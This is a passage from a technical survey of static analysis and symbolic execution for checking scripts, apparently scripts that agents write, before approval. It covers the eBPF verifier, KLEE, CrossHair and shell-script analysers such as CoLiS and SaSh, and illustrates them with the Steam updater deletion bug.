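| Scripts with spurious warnings | 11 | 11 |
| Scripts where a value might act as an option | 39 | 31 |

The first two rows are good results for a tool with such simple summaries. The third shows that a justified warning can still be useless. Many commands treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, which is dangerous for some of them. For example, `-e` makes Perl execute the text that follows. ABash therefore warns whenever an unknown value might begin with a hyphen. About four-fifths of the repository scripts and half of the start-up scripts triggered this warning, which often made the rest of the output hard to find. Most cases were not exploitable.

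### Language models that choose the summaries

Much of the skill in abstract interpretation is choosing summaries that are precise where it matters and quick to compute elsewhere. In the invoice script, `month` needs a pattern as its summary after the date check, while a prefix is enough for most other strings. A language model could probably infer this from the variable's name and the surrounding code.

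AbsInt-AI uses a language model to make this kind of choice for JavaScript. A program can create any number of objects in memory, so an analyser has to group them under a limited number of summaries. If it groups an invoice that has an `amount` with one that doesn't, it will warn that `amount` may be missing from both. The language model groups each object using clues such as names and how the program uses it.

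The model can't make the analysis unsound, because it only chooses among summaries that all cover the real object. A bad choice leads to more false alarms or a slower analysis. Wei, Zhang and Urban (2025), in *Hallucination-Resilient LLM-Driven Sound and Tunable Static Analysis*, apply the same principle in a small prototype called llmaam. Their example calls one function twice, with 1 and then with 2. If the analyser stores both arguments in the same place, it concludes that each call may have received either number. Storing them separately lets it tell which call received which number. A known theorem guarantees that the analysis is sound however the analyser assigns these places, as long as their number is finite, so llmaam can let a language model assign them.

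Wang, Pei and Solar-Lezama (2025), in *ABSINT-AI*, reported up to 70% fewer false alarms in bug detection. The 2026 conference version reports up to 34% fewer than analysers that use a fixed grouping, when finding reads from undefined or null values. The language model did 25% better when it could interact with the analysis than when it had to predict the grouping directly. Xu and Møller (2026), in *JavaScript Pointer Analysis with Adaptive Heap Abstraction*, used adaptive grouping without a language model to double the average speed of an analysis on 96 difficult programs, with almost no loss of precision.

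Asking a model to carry out the whole analysis is riskier. *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters* (2025) had language models perform abstract interpretation on 22 programs from a verification competition. The models could follow the method but made logical errors, especially on programs with complex structure. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, but as Wei and colleagues point out, there is no general way to check such an answer automatically, so an approver could not tell a correct analysis from one that only looks correct.

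Some questions can't be answered from the code, such as what the billing API returns when the month is empty. *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) proposes using a language model for these and keeping track of its findings as abstract interpretation does. The model looks for evidence about one claim at a time, for instance "the API returns no invoices if the month is empty". The summary is a pair of values, one for the strength of the evidence for the claim and one for the strength of the evidence against it. Each value can be absent (⊥), weak (*w*) or strong (*s*).

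In the paper's example, a first look at the documentation of a third-party parser gives weak support for the claim that the parser is safe, so the summary is ⟨*w*, ⊥⟩. A later, more targeted search finds strong evidence against the claim, which is summarized as ⟨⊥, *s*⟩. The join is ⟨*w*, *s*⟩, and any claim that depends on the parser goes back on the list to be rechecked. The process has to end because evidence can only become stronger and there are just three levels. But the summaries cover only the evidence that the model found, so the method can't make up for a page of documentation that the model overlooked. Mitchell and Wang describe work in progress and have not yet built or tested a system.

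### The eBPF verifier

Linux has used abstract interpretation for years to decide whether untrusted code may run. eBPF lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as filtering network traffic. A faulty program could crash the machine or expose its memory, so an analyser in the kernel, the *verifier*, checks each program before it is loaded and rejects any that it can't prove safe.

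The verifier's task is easier than analysing Python. An eBPF program has 11 registers (slots that each hold one number or memory address), no `eval`, and a fixed set of kernel functions it can call. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes the five domains the verifier uses for each register. Four are intervals, one for each way the program can read the register (as a signed or unsigned number, using all 64 bits or only the lower 32). The fifth records each bit as 0, 1 or unknown (x). In this domain, `01x0` stands for exactly 4 and 6, whereas any interval containing both would also include 5.

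The verifier uses each domain to narrow the others, but only partly. Suppose a register's interval is [10, 14] and its bits are `1x0x`, which stands for 8, 9, 12 and 13. Only 12 and 13 fit both. The verifier passes little more than the outer limits from one domain to another, so it narrows the interval only to [10, 13], which still includes 10 and 11.

The eBPF verifier follows each path separately instead of joining branches. This avoids the loss of precision that joins cause, but it can mean examining a great many paths. To save work, the verifier stops following a path that reaches an instruction in a state already covered by an earlier, accepted one, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page. It also rejects any program that requires it to examine more than one million instructions, counted across all the paths it explores. It used to reject every loop, but since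 2019 it has accepted loops it can show are bounded.

The verifier rejects many safe programs. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example that writes two blocks of data one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The first block takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position *u* and has a maximum length of 800 − *u*, so it always ends by byte 800. The verifier summarises the start and the length separately, and both get the interval [0, 800]. It then adds them:

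[0, 800] + [0, 800] = [0, 1600]

It concludes that the program may write beyond the buffer, because intervals can't record that one number grows exactly as the other shrinks. Some domains track such relations, but they are too slow and complicated to put in the kernel.

*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made so that the verifier would accept their programs. In every case the original program was safe. The most common change, accounting for 27 of the 72, was to split up a large program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of one program had to split it into seven.

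The compiler can also cause a rejection. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) describes a correct two-line program that the verifier rejects because the compiler, with optimisation off, compiled it into a form that hid where a value came from. The error message gives the instruction at which the verifier stopped, although the verifier had lost the necessary information earlier. A developer has to reconstruct the cause from a log, as would an agent whose script failed a similar check.

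The verifier also has faults, and one kind persisted in Linux for more than three years. Suppose the bits of a register show that it holds exactly 15, while its interval is still [0, 15], and the program tests whether the value is at most 10. No run can take the branch where the test succeeds, but an older version of the verifier checked only the interval and followed that branch. It narrowed the interval to [0, 10], then raised the lower end to 15 because of the bits, which produced [15, 10], an interval whose lower end is above its upper end. The verifier cannot represent ⊥, so it reset the register to "any value" and continued along the impossible path.

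The verifier sometimes followed branches that could never run. This didn't let unsafe programs in, but it made the verifier reject safe ones and waste its limited analysis steps on dead code. According to Vishwanathan and colleagues, one such failure blocked valid networking programs after a machine restarted and cut connectivity across an entire cluster of servers. Their fix checks at each branch whether any value fits all five summaries, and abandons the branch if none does. It slows the verifier by about 1.5%, and the main Linux kernel has already adopted its central operation.

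Another way to reduce false alarms is to keep the verifier simple and let the user supply a proof. When a check fails, the verifier outputs a formula that is true when the program takes this path and the check fails. A solver outside the kernel proves that no values satisfy the formula, and a small checker inside the kernel confirms each step of the proof. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof has 33 steps. Such systems have allowed thousands of safe programs that the verifier used to reject.

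The kernel then relies on the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an existing checker, including cases where it accepted steps without checking them, and showed that a forged proof could make the kernel accept an unsafe program. Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula has no solution. It is also 1.3 times as fast as the existing checker.

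## Symbolic execution and path explosion

An abstract interpreter can warn that the invoice script may delete the whole archive, but the warning doesn't include an input that would cause the deletion. *Symbolic execution* can find such an input. It runs the script with symbols in place of inputs, then solves for the values that lead down a particular path. *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) describes the method and EFFIGY, an IBM system that let a programmer choose which way the symbolic run should go at each branch.

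### From symbols to a concrete input

The engine keeps two records for each path. The first gives the value of every variable as a formula over the input symbols. For example, if `x` holds the symbol *a*, then `y = x + 1` gives `y` the formula *a* + 1. The second is the *path condition*, the logical formula that inputs must satisfy for the script to take this path. It starts as "true".

Suppose the path condition so far is *P* and the script reaches a test *q*. The engine passes two formulas to the solver, *P* ∧ *q* and *P* ∧ ¬*q*. If only one has a solution, every run on this path takes the same branch, and so does the engine. If both have solutions, the engine *forks* into two copies, one with path condition *P* ∧ *q* and the other with *P* ∧ ¬*q*. King showed that every completed path has at least one real input that follows it, and that no input satisfies the conditions of two different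 paths.

In the invoice script, let *m* stand for `month`, and let `archive_dir` be `/srv/archive`. The billing service's replies are inputs too. Let *n* be the number of invoices in the first reply, and let *x* be true if that reply has a `next`. The shortest path to a deletion looks like this:

| Test | What the engine does | Path condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `while page:` | `page` is 1, so there is no fork | true |
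| Does the reply contain an invoice? | Forks and follows "no" | *n* = 0 |
| `while page:` again | Forks and follows "no `next`" | *n* = 0 ∧ ¬*x* |
| `if count == 0:` | `count` is 0, so there is no fork | unchanged |
| Inside `os.path.join`: does *m* start with a slash? | Forks and follows "no" | *n* = 0 ∧ ¬*x* ∧ ¬prefix("/", *m*) |

The script now deletes the path `"/srv/archive/" + m`. To find out whether this can be the archive itself, the engine adds one more condition:

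*n* = 0 ∧ ¬*x* ∧ ¬prefix("/", *m*) ∧ "/srv/archive/" + *m* = "/srv/archive/"

Only the empty string satisfies the last equation, so the solver returns `month = ""`. On the other branch of the final fork, where `month` starts with a slash, it finds `/srv/archive/`, which also destroys the archive. The equation still misses other spellings of the same folder, such as `/srv/archive/.`, which is the joined path when `month` is a single dot. A careful approver would have the engine resolve every `.` and `..` before comparing folders.

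Anyone can repeat the resulting test by running `python invoices.py "" /srv/archive` on a copy of the archive, answering the first request with an empty list, and checking what is left. The approver doesn't have to trust the engine or understand the formula, and the agent gets an exact case to fix. However, the solver was free to use an empty reply, which the real billing service may never send.

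If the agent adds the date check from the previous section, the path condition also requires *m* to match `[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}`. The formula then has no solution, which proves that no run on this path can delete the archive.

### KLEE and the Unix commands

In *KLEE* (2008), Cadar, Dunbar and Engler tested a symbolic execution engine of the same name on real C programs. They ran it for about an hour on each of the 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, which include Unix commands such as `ls` and `chmod`. The inputs it generated exercised 84.5% of the programs' lines, compared with 67.7% for the developers' own tests, which had accumulated over fifteen years.

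KLEE also found ten crash-causing bugs, three of them more than 15 years old. One was in `pr`, which lays out text for printing. Backspaces in the text could make the column position negative, and `pr` then wrote past the end of a buffer. The developers confirmed and fixed all ten bugs within two days. Cadar and colleagues say debugging was easy because KLEE produced inputs that reproduce each failure on the unmodified program.

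Crashing is only one way a script can do harm. KLEE checks only for low-level errors and violations of user-written assertions, so an approver would have to write "never delete the archive" as an assertion for KLEE to check it.

KLEE can also compare two programs. The researchers gave pairs of supposedly equivalent commands the same symbolic input and searched for cases where the outputs differed. In one pair, `tee ""` finished normally in one version and ran forever in the other. An approver could use this when an agent edits an approved script. If the engine shows that both versions have the same effects on every path, the earlier approval can stand. Otherwise it produces an input on which they differ.

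### How the paths multiply

If the billing service returns a single page with 20 invoices, the script branches on whether each amount is above $10,000, so it has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths. An engine that explores 1,000 paths a second needs about 17 minutes. The number of paths doubles with each additional invoice, a problem called *path explosion*. With 40 invoices there are about 1.1 trillion paths, which would take the same engine about 35 years.

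A thousand paths a second is optimistic for Python. A recent release of CrossHair, a symbolic execution engine for Python, reduced the fixed overhead of each path by about 1.3 milliseconds, according to its *Changelog*. That reduction alone is more than the one millisecond per path assumed here.

The engine doesn't know the number of invoices in advance, either. If a page can hold anything from 0 to 20, the number of paths for one page is 2⁰ + 2¹ + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,151. The `next` loop then makes the total infinite. Let *x*ₖ be true if reply *k* has a `next`. The condition for a run with exactly *k* pages includes

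*x*₁ ∧ *x*₂ ∧ … ∧ *x*ₖ₋₁ ∧ ¬*x*ₖ

This can hold for every positive integer *k*, so there are infinitely many paths even if every page is empty. KLEE handles loops in the same way. *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) explains that each extra iteration adds conditions and creates a new path.

Symbolic execution can run out of memory as well as time. When Cadar and colleagues limited KLEE to one gigabyte of memory, it had up to 95,982 unfinished paths at once while testing `hostid`, a command that only prints the machine's identifier.

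Path explosion makes some questions harder to answer than others. The run that destroys the archive needs no invoices and only one page, so it is among the shortest paths in the script, and an engine that tries short paths first will find it almost immediately. A fault that appears only after 40 invoices in a particular combination would take far longer to find, and proving that no such fault exists is harder still.

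### Ways to explore fewer paths

*Bounded unrolling* stops a loop after a fixed number of rounds. With a limit of three pages, the engine still finds the deletion, but it doesn't check longer runs and can't establish whether the script ever stops. *Verifying a Sparse Matrix Algorithm Using Symbolic Execution* (2025) notes that users have to set small bounds when a loop depends on a symbolic value. If the agent rewrites the invoice loop with a maximum of 100 pages, unrolling 100 rounds covers every possible number of pages, although the engine still has to handle the invoices on each page.

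A *loop invariant*, a statement that is true at the start of every round, lets an engine pass over a loop without unrolling it. Li, Meng and Duck (2025), in *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution*, point out that automatic methods for finding one may work only for simple loops. "`count` is zero or more" is an invariant of the invoice loop, but it is so weak that the engine again raises the false alarm about months that do have invoices.

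*Merging* combines paths that meet again after a branch. Suppose the engine counts the posts to the auditors in a variable *p*, and let *a*₁ to *a*₂₀ be the amounts of the 20 invoices. After the first invoice, one state has *p* = 1 with the condition *a*₁ > 10,000, and the other has *p* = 0 with the opposite condition. A merged state covers both:

*p* = ite(*a*₁ > 10,000, 1, 0)

Here ite(*c*, *u*, *v*) means "*u* if *c* is true, otherwise *v*". The two conditions cancel out, because every amount satisfies one of them. If the engine merges after every invoice, it ends with

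*p* = ite(*a*₁ > 10,000, 1, 0) + … + ite(*a*₂₀ > 10,000, 1, 0)

This is one state instead of 1,048,576. The engine can merge its record of effects in the same way, which gives the approver 20 lines of the form "invoice *i* goes to the audit address if its amount is above $10,000".

Merging adds no impossible values, unlike a join in abstract interpretation. *Efficient State Merging in Symbolic Execution* (Kuznetsov, Kinder and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a program that sets `x` to 0 if the input is negative and to 5 otherwise. The merged value is ite(*X* < 0, 0, 5), where *X* is the input, whereas a join of intervals would give [0, 5].

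Merging states makes the formulas harder to solve. In a separate state, *p* is an ordinary number and the engine can evaluate `p > 15` by itself. In the merged state, the solver has to consider 20 choices at once, so some of the explosion moves from the engine to the solver. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which merging everything increased the solving time for two of three programs. Their method, built on KLEE, estimates how often later tests will use the variables that differ between states, and merges the states only if the estimate is low. It sped up the analysis of Coreutils by several orders of magnitude. *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (2023) describes a way to make merged formulas more compact, but reports that solvers were often slower on the compact formulas unless they used a method designed for them.

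Merging doesn't end the `next` loop, since every additional page brings new symbols. For some questions, *pruning* works better. An engine can always drop a path whose condition has no solution, which takes only the time for the query. It can also drop paths that are possible but can't lead to the harm being checked for. In the invoice script `count` never decreases, so once it reaches 1 the script can't reach the deletion. An engine that detects this can discard every state with an invoice in it, including all 1,048,576 paths from the example. TracerX, on the programme of the KLEE 2024 workshop, adds pruning of this general kind to symbolic execution. The engine can discard these paths only when checking for the deletion, and would need them to find out what the script sends to the auditors.

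That leaves the paths with any number of empty pages, all of which reach the deletion. If the script has the date check, one solver query can cover them all. The condition that `month` matches the date pattern conflicts with the condition that the joined path equals the archive's. The loop changes neither `month` nor `archive_dir`, so the same conflict arises however many pages it processes. A well-chosen query can therefore produce a proof even for a script with infinitely many paths. Baldoni and colleagues describe a technique that extracts the smallest conflicting set of conditions from an impossible path and uses it to rule out every other path that contains the same set.

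An approver can also narrow the inputs by fixing `month` at `2026-11`, but the result then doesn't apply to any other month.

*Function summaries* let the engine avoid re-exploring a function each time the script calls it. A summary of `os.path.join` would have one case for a second part that starts with a slash and others for a relative part. Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that applying an exact summary takes almost as much work as analysing the function again, because the function's branches reappear inside the formulas. Loops can have summaries too, but early methods could summarise only variables that change by a fixed amount each round, as `count` does. The invoice script has a branch inside two nested loops, and Baldoni and colleagues list precise summaries of nested loops as an open problem.

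*Search heuristics* choose which path to extend next but don't change the number of paths. KLEE alternates between two. One favours states close to code that hasn't yet run. The other walks down the tree of forks from the start and picks a side at random each time, which keeps a loop that produces many new states from taking over the search. Three forks lead to the empty `month`, so a random walk through the invoice script has about one chance in eight of taking that path. An engine that always chose "one more invoice" would never leave the inner loop. Even a good heuristic only helps the engine find harm sooner, and if the search ends early, some paths will still be unexplored.

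### "None found" and "none exists"

A search may find no harmful path because it has checked every path or because it has run out of time. If it has checked every path, the result is a proof that no harmful path exists, provided that the engine has modelled the script and its surroundings correctly. Cadar and colleagues used KLEE to prove that two ways of computing a remainder agree for every non-zero divisor, which required checking only two paths. If the search ran out of time, the approver knows only that the paths it explored were harmless.

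A run can also be incomplete because the engine reached a loop bound or the solver gave up on a formula. The engine has to distinguish these results from paths it has proved impossible. *SymFC* (2026) describes a symbolic evaluator for Haskell that uses one marker for an impossible path and another for a path it abandoned at the depth limit. If a tool reported both as "no problem found", an approver could mistake an unfinished search for a proof.

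*Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2026) shows how rarely a search of real software finishes. The researchers ran CrossHair on 5,406 functions from eleven open-source web applications written in Python. An AI agent had written a *contract* for each function, which states what the function requires and what it must deliver. CrossHair explored 28.6% of the functions to at least 25 paths without finding a violation, but only 3.6% exhaustively. The researchers call even an exhaustive search strong evidence rather than proof, because it relies on the contracts and on a simplified model of the database.

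The model also produced false alarms. CrossHair reported violations in 39.1% of the functions, but most came from database contents that could never occur in the real application. The researchers filtered these out with a second agent that judged each report and with tests against the unmodified application.

Engines also have bugs. CrossHair's changelog records that an error in comparing certain arrays made earlier versions confirm contracts that had counterexamples. An approver can easily check a reported violation by running the code on the reported input, but has no comparable check for a report that there are no violations.

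### What solvers find hard

Even a short path can have a condition that the solver can't handle. *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026) lists floating-point numbers, strings and nonlinear arithmetic as weak points. No method can solve every formula that multiplies unknown whole numbers. Baldoni and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which most solver timeouts came from division and remainders.

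Hash functions are even harder for the solver. Suppose a script deletes a folder only if the SHA-256 hash of its argument equals a fixed value. To find an argument that triggers the deletion, the solver would have to invert the hash, which SHA-256 is designed to make infeasible. Someone who wanted to hide a harmful branch from symbolic execution could put it behind such a test.

Strings and dictionaries make even ordinary scripts hard to execute symbolically. CrossHair can analyse most regular expressions only if the pattern is fixed, as it is in the date check. Until a recent release, a call that padded a string to a given width could stall its solver. A dictionary may lack a given key, so `reply["invoices"]` adds a path on which the script crashes.

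A symbolic execution engine can treat floating-point numbers as real numbers, which are easier to solve for, but it will then conclude that 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, which is false in Python. According to CrossHair's changelog, modelling the fractional power of a negative number as a real number could hang the solver past its time limit. CrossHair now computes such powers from concrete values, which limits the cases it covers.

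Solving can take up most of the running time even when it succeeds. KLEE spent 92% of its time in the solver before the researchers added two optimisations. The first leaves out conditions that share no symbols with the query, so a query about `month` would not include the 20 invoice amounts. The second reuses earlier answers. Together they reduced the average number of queries on a fixed workload from 13,717 to 699, and the running time from 300 seconds to 20. *Symbolon* (2026) instead rewrites the program before KLEE analyses it. Across 32 programs, the average time per query fell from 18.3 seconds to 1.2. Some of the rewrites fix a symbolic size or limit, so the analysis no longer covers other values.

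### Why Python and JavaScript are harder than C

KLEE analyses C after a compiler has turned it into simple instructions on values of known size, and it can translate each instruction exactly into a formula. A solver needs a type for every symbol, but Python variables have no fixed types. In the invoice script, `reply.get("next")` could return a number, a string, a list or nothing, and `while page` stops on 0 or an empty string. JavaScript adds automatic conversions, so `"5" + 1` is the string `"51"` while `"5" - 1` is the number 4. If a value's type is unknown, an engine may have to explore a separate path for each possible type.

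CrossHair calls the real Python function instead of translating its source. According to CrossHair's *How Does It Work?*, it passes in objects that behave like ordinary values but hold solver formulas. When Python reaches an `if` and needs a true or false value, the object queries Z3, a widely used solver. If both answers are possible, CrossHair picks one at random, adds it to the path condition and records it so that a later call can take the other branch.

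It covers Python's built-in types, user-defined classes and much of the standard library. Recent releases handle dates and parts of `json` better. Older engines cover much less. pysym's *What is Implemented* lists dictionaries, files, sets and classes as not implemented.

CrossHair can't analyse the invoice script as it stands, because it works on functions and the script has none. Someone has to put the code into a function, declare the types and state the requirement. For the deletion alone, this would be enough:

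```python
import os

def deletion_target(month: str) -> str:
    '''
    post: __return__ != "/srv/archive/"
    '''
    return os.path.join("/srv/archive", month)
```

The line that begins with `post:` is the contract. CrossHair searches for a `month` that breaks it, such as the empty string. An agent could write such a function together with its script, but the approver would then have to check that the function matches the script. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) reports that CrossHair treats data of a type it can't handle as a number or a string, and neither represents a billing reply well.

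Analysing the whole script in this way could also be dangerous. CrossHair's *Limitations* warns that the tool actually runs the code and may pass it any arguments. CrossHair tries to block disk and network access, but C modules can get around the block. An approver who wrapped the original script in a function and analysed it on a machine with access to `/srv/archive` would be relying on that block to protect the archive. It is safer to replace `rmtree` and the network calls with harmless stand-ins first, or to run the analysis in a container that holds nothing of value.

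The stand-ins also determine how much CrossHair can analyse. In the study of web applications, it could execute only 4.5% of the functions on its own, but 81% with the agent's model of the database. The full system, including the agent's own observations while writing contracts, found 1,050 bugs that a test could reproduce. CrossHair found 221 of them, mostly crashes on unusual inputs such as empty strings and missing fields. When the researchers simply had the same language model inspect the code, it found 1,824 bugs but missed about a third of CrossHair's. The invoice script's fault also depends on an empty string, but the script deletes files without crashing, so CrossHair would need a contract like the one above to report it. The study covered eleven established open-source applications, so its results may not hold for short scripts that an agent writes for a single task.

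A language model can also help translate Python into formulas. In *Python Symbolic Execution with LLM-powered Code Generation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o-mini to turn each step of a path into code for the Z3 solver. They tested 111 paths from published solutions to programming exercises. The simple engine they started from solved none of them, because it didn't support lists or variables without declared types. With the language model, the system produced a correct input for 70. In one failure, the model's code referred to an old version of a variable, so Z3 marked a possible path as impossible.

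## Symbolic execution of shell scripts

Agents also write scripts for the shell, the program that reads and runs commands such as `ls` and `rm`. Symbolic execution is harder for shell scripts than for Python because a shell script runs other programs to do most of its work, and because the shell rewrites each command before running it.

### Why shell is hard to predict

Programmers call this rewriting *word expansion*. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) describes seven kinds of expansion in four stages. The shell first replaces `~` with a home folder, `$x` with a variable's value, `$(...)` with the output of the commands inside it, and `$((...))` with the result of a calculation. It then splits unquoted values at spaces (the source of the bugs that ABash looks for), replaces patterns such as `*.txt` with the names of matching files, and removes the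 quotation marks. Since `$(...)` can contain any commands, an analyser may have to execute part of the script symbolically to determine what arguments another command will receive.

Some shell scripts cannot be parsed without running them. The `alias` command gives a word a new meaning, so whether a later `for` starts a loop can depend on whether an earlier program succeeded. Such scripts are rare in practice. *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* (Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2017) reports only 2 uses of `alias` and 42 of `eval` in the installation scripts of Debian, a Linux distribution.

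External commands are a bigger obstacle. `rm` and `git` are separate programs, often compiled, and the script's text doesn't describe what they do. A command's effects also depend on the file system. `cd build` works only if a folder named `build` exists, and whether it works determines where later commands that use relative paths act.

Almost any command can fail, and the shell usually continues to the next line. Each command is therefore a hidden branch that can double the number of paths. Even `rm a b c` has eight possible outcomes, because it may delete any subset of the three files.

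An analyser also needs an exact account of the shell. The official definition, in the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, is written in prose and leaves dozens of points unspecified. Greenberg and Blatt wrote an executable definition called Smoosh, which is also a working shell. According to their 2020 slides, Smoosh failed none of the 418 tests in the POSIX suite, while dash, Debian's default shell, failed 20. Smoosh can simulate the operating system instead of calling it, so a user can step through a script and see each expansion without touching real files. It doesn't search for harmful runs, but other researchers can test their analysers against it.

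### The Steam updater bug

In 2015 an updater for Steam, Valve's games platform, deleted all the files that some Linux users owned. These lines caused it:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# ... 342 more lines ...
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The second line is meant to find the folder that contains the script, and the last line empties that folder before a new version goes in. `$0` is the name under which the user started the script. The result depends on whether that name includes a folder:

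| Step | Started as `/opt/steam/update.sh` | Started as `update.sh` |
|---|---|---|
| `${0%/*}` drops the last slash and what follows | `/opt/steam` | `update.sh`, since there is no slash |
| `cd` tries to enter that folder | Succeeds | Fails, because `update.sh` is a file |
| `&& echo $PWD` prints the current folder if `cd` succeeded | `/opt/steam` | Doesn't run |
| `STEAMROOT` receives the printed text | `/opt/steam` | Empty |
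| The last line becomes | `rm -rf /opt/steam/*` | `rm -rf /*` |

`rm -rf /*` deletes everything on the machine that the user has permission to delete. The invoice script has much the same fault when `month` is empty.

ShellCheck, the most widely used linter for shell, gave no relevant warning at the time. Its developers later added a rule for this pattern, but the current version still gives the warning after a correct fix that runs `rm` only if `STEAMROOT` isn't empty. It also misses the bug if someone moves the final slash from the last line to the end of the assignment. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives two attempted fixes that differ by one character. The first runs `rm` only if the folder is not the root of the file system. The second uses `=` instead of `!=`, so it runs `rm` only if the folder is the root. Telling them apart requires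 following the values through the script, which ShellCheck's patterns don't do.

### CoLiS and the Debian installation scripts

The CoLiS project applied symbolic execution to the scripts that Debian packages run when someone installs, upgrades or removes them. These scripts have full control of the machine, so a mistake in one can delete files that belong to other packages. *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* (Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2020) describes the method and its results on 28,814 scripts.

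CoLiS first translates each script into a simpler language that makes word splitting explicit. It then executes the translation with known values for the variables but an unknown file system. This suits Debian's scripts because the installer calls them with a few fixed arguments, and most of their variables never change. CoLiS represents the file system as a tree and describes each command by how it changes the tree. It describes `rm /etc/rancid/lg.conf` with two cases. If the path leads to a file, the command succeeds and removes only `lg.conf` from the tree. Otherwise, the command fails and the tree stays the same.

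CoLiS followed the error cases and found that the package `rancid-cgi` can fail to install. Its script runs `rm` on `/etc/rancid/apache.conf`, which fails if that path is a folder, because plain `rm` can't remove folders.

The translator accepted 77% of the scripts. Becker and colleagues then tried to run 113,328 scenarios, such as installing or removing a package, and completed 40% of them and parts of another 12%. Most failures came from commands or command features that CoLiS had no description for. The project reported 152 bugs to Debian between 2016 and 2019, and more than two-thirds now have fixes, according to the later paper *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts*. Symbolic execution found only 5 of the 152. Simple checks of the scripts' text found 95, mostly breaches of Debian's rules, such as leaving out the setting that makes a script stop at the first error.

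CoLiS offers an unusually strong guarantee for a research tool. Automated provers checked that its symbolic interpreter covers every state that a translated script can reach within the loop limit. The guarantee doesn't extend to the translation from shell, which the researchers tested but did not prove correct, or to file permissions, which the model leaves out.

### How SaSh represents a script

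*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, 2026) presents SaSh, a symbolic execution engine for shell scripts in general. Unlike CoLiS, SaSh must handle unknown variables as well as an unknown file system, and it aims to find serious bugs quickly rather than cover every run.

For each execution path, SaSh records the path condition, a list of assertions to check, and a model of the file system. It also tracks variables, functions, the shell's settings, the last command's exit status, and whether the script has ended. An assertion might be that a deletion doesn't touch a *critical path*, a location such as `/` or `/home` that a script should never delete.

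SaSh summarises an unknown string by its known beginning, its known ending and how many words it may split into. In `rm $1/usr`, the argument `$1` is unknown, so SaSh summarises `$1/usr` as text that ends in `/usr` and splits into one or more words. If `$1` ends in a space, the shell splits the text before the slash, and `rm` would try to delete `/usr`, the folder that holds most of the system's programs. A 2001 installer for Apple's iTunes contained code like this and wiped users' drives. ABash also counts words, but SaSh can identify which folder is at risk because it tracks known endings.

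The file-system model is a flat list that gives each path one of four states: file, folder, deleted or unknown. It also records whether the script has read the file. There is no tree, so the model has no record that `/srv/archive/2026-11` lies inside `/srv/archive`. In the script below, the second command must fail because the first has deleted the folder that contains `config`, but a flat list treats the two paths as unrelated:

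```sh
rm -r "$1"
cat "$1/config"
```

A tree such as CoLiS's can represent this, but a flat list works with paths the analyser doesn't know, and the solver can handle it quickly.

SaSh describes each external command by a *command specification*, a set of rules for what the command requires and what changes when it succeeds or fails:

| Command | Requirement | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
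| `cat p` | `p` is a file | The script has read `p`, and some text goes to the output | No change |
| `rm p` | `p` is a file that the script has read | `p` is deleted | No change |
| `rm -r p` | `p` is a folder, or a file that the script has read | `p` is deleted | No change |
| `test a = b` | None | `a` equals `b` | `a` differs from `b` |

Checking whether a script overwrites a file before anything has read it is a rough test for data loss. If a script runs `mv a x.txt` and then `mv b x.txt`, the second command overwrites the contents of `a` before anything has read them. SaSh used this rule to explain how a computing cluster user lost files. The script passed a list of files to `mv` with a single destination, so if the destination wasn't an existing folder, each file replaced the one before.

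### Optimistic execution

If SaSh explored the failure of every command, it would face the path explosion described above and warn about nearly every script. It therefore makes two optimistic assumptions. It treats every command as either succeeding completely or failing completely, and it considers failure only where the script tests for it, for example with `if`, `&&` or `||`.

In the Steam updater, `&&` is such a test, so SaSh forks at `cd`. On the branch where `cd` fails, there is no output, so the path condition becomes `STEAMROOT = ""`. When SaSh reaches `rm`, the specification marks `/*` as deleted, which violates the assertion that no critical path is deleted. SaSh then reports a deletion of `/*` "due to empty $STEAMROOT".

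The warning doesn't include an input that triggers the bug, though producing such inputs was the main advantage of symbolic execution described in the previous section. SaSh replaces `${0%/*}` with a new unknown string, so it can't connect the script's name to the failure of `cd`. A developer still has to work out that starting the script as `update.sh` causes the deletion.

SaSh assumes that a command succeeds unless the script explicitly tests whether it did. This prevents an explosion in the number of paths, but it can hide a bug. Suppose an agent puts `cd build` on one line and `rm -rf *` on the next. If `build` doesn't exist, `cd` fails and the script empties whatever folder it was already in. SaSh doesn't explore this run because the script never tests whether `cd` succeeded.

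SaSh also counts a path as a violation only if every run on it does harm. If *P* is the path condition and *S* is the assertion that a deletion is safe, SaSh checks whether *P* ∧ *S* has no solution. An ordinary search for harm checks whether *P* ∧ ¬*S* has a solution, which takes only one harmful run on the path. The Steam bug meets SaSh's stricter test because `STEAMROOT` is always empty on the failure path.

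The invoice script's fault does not. Written in shell, its deletion might be:

```sh
rm -rf "/srv/archive/$month"
```

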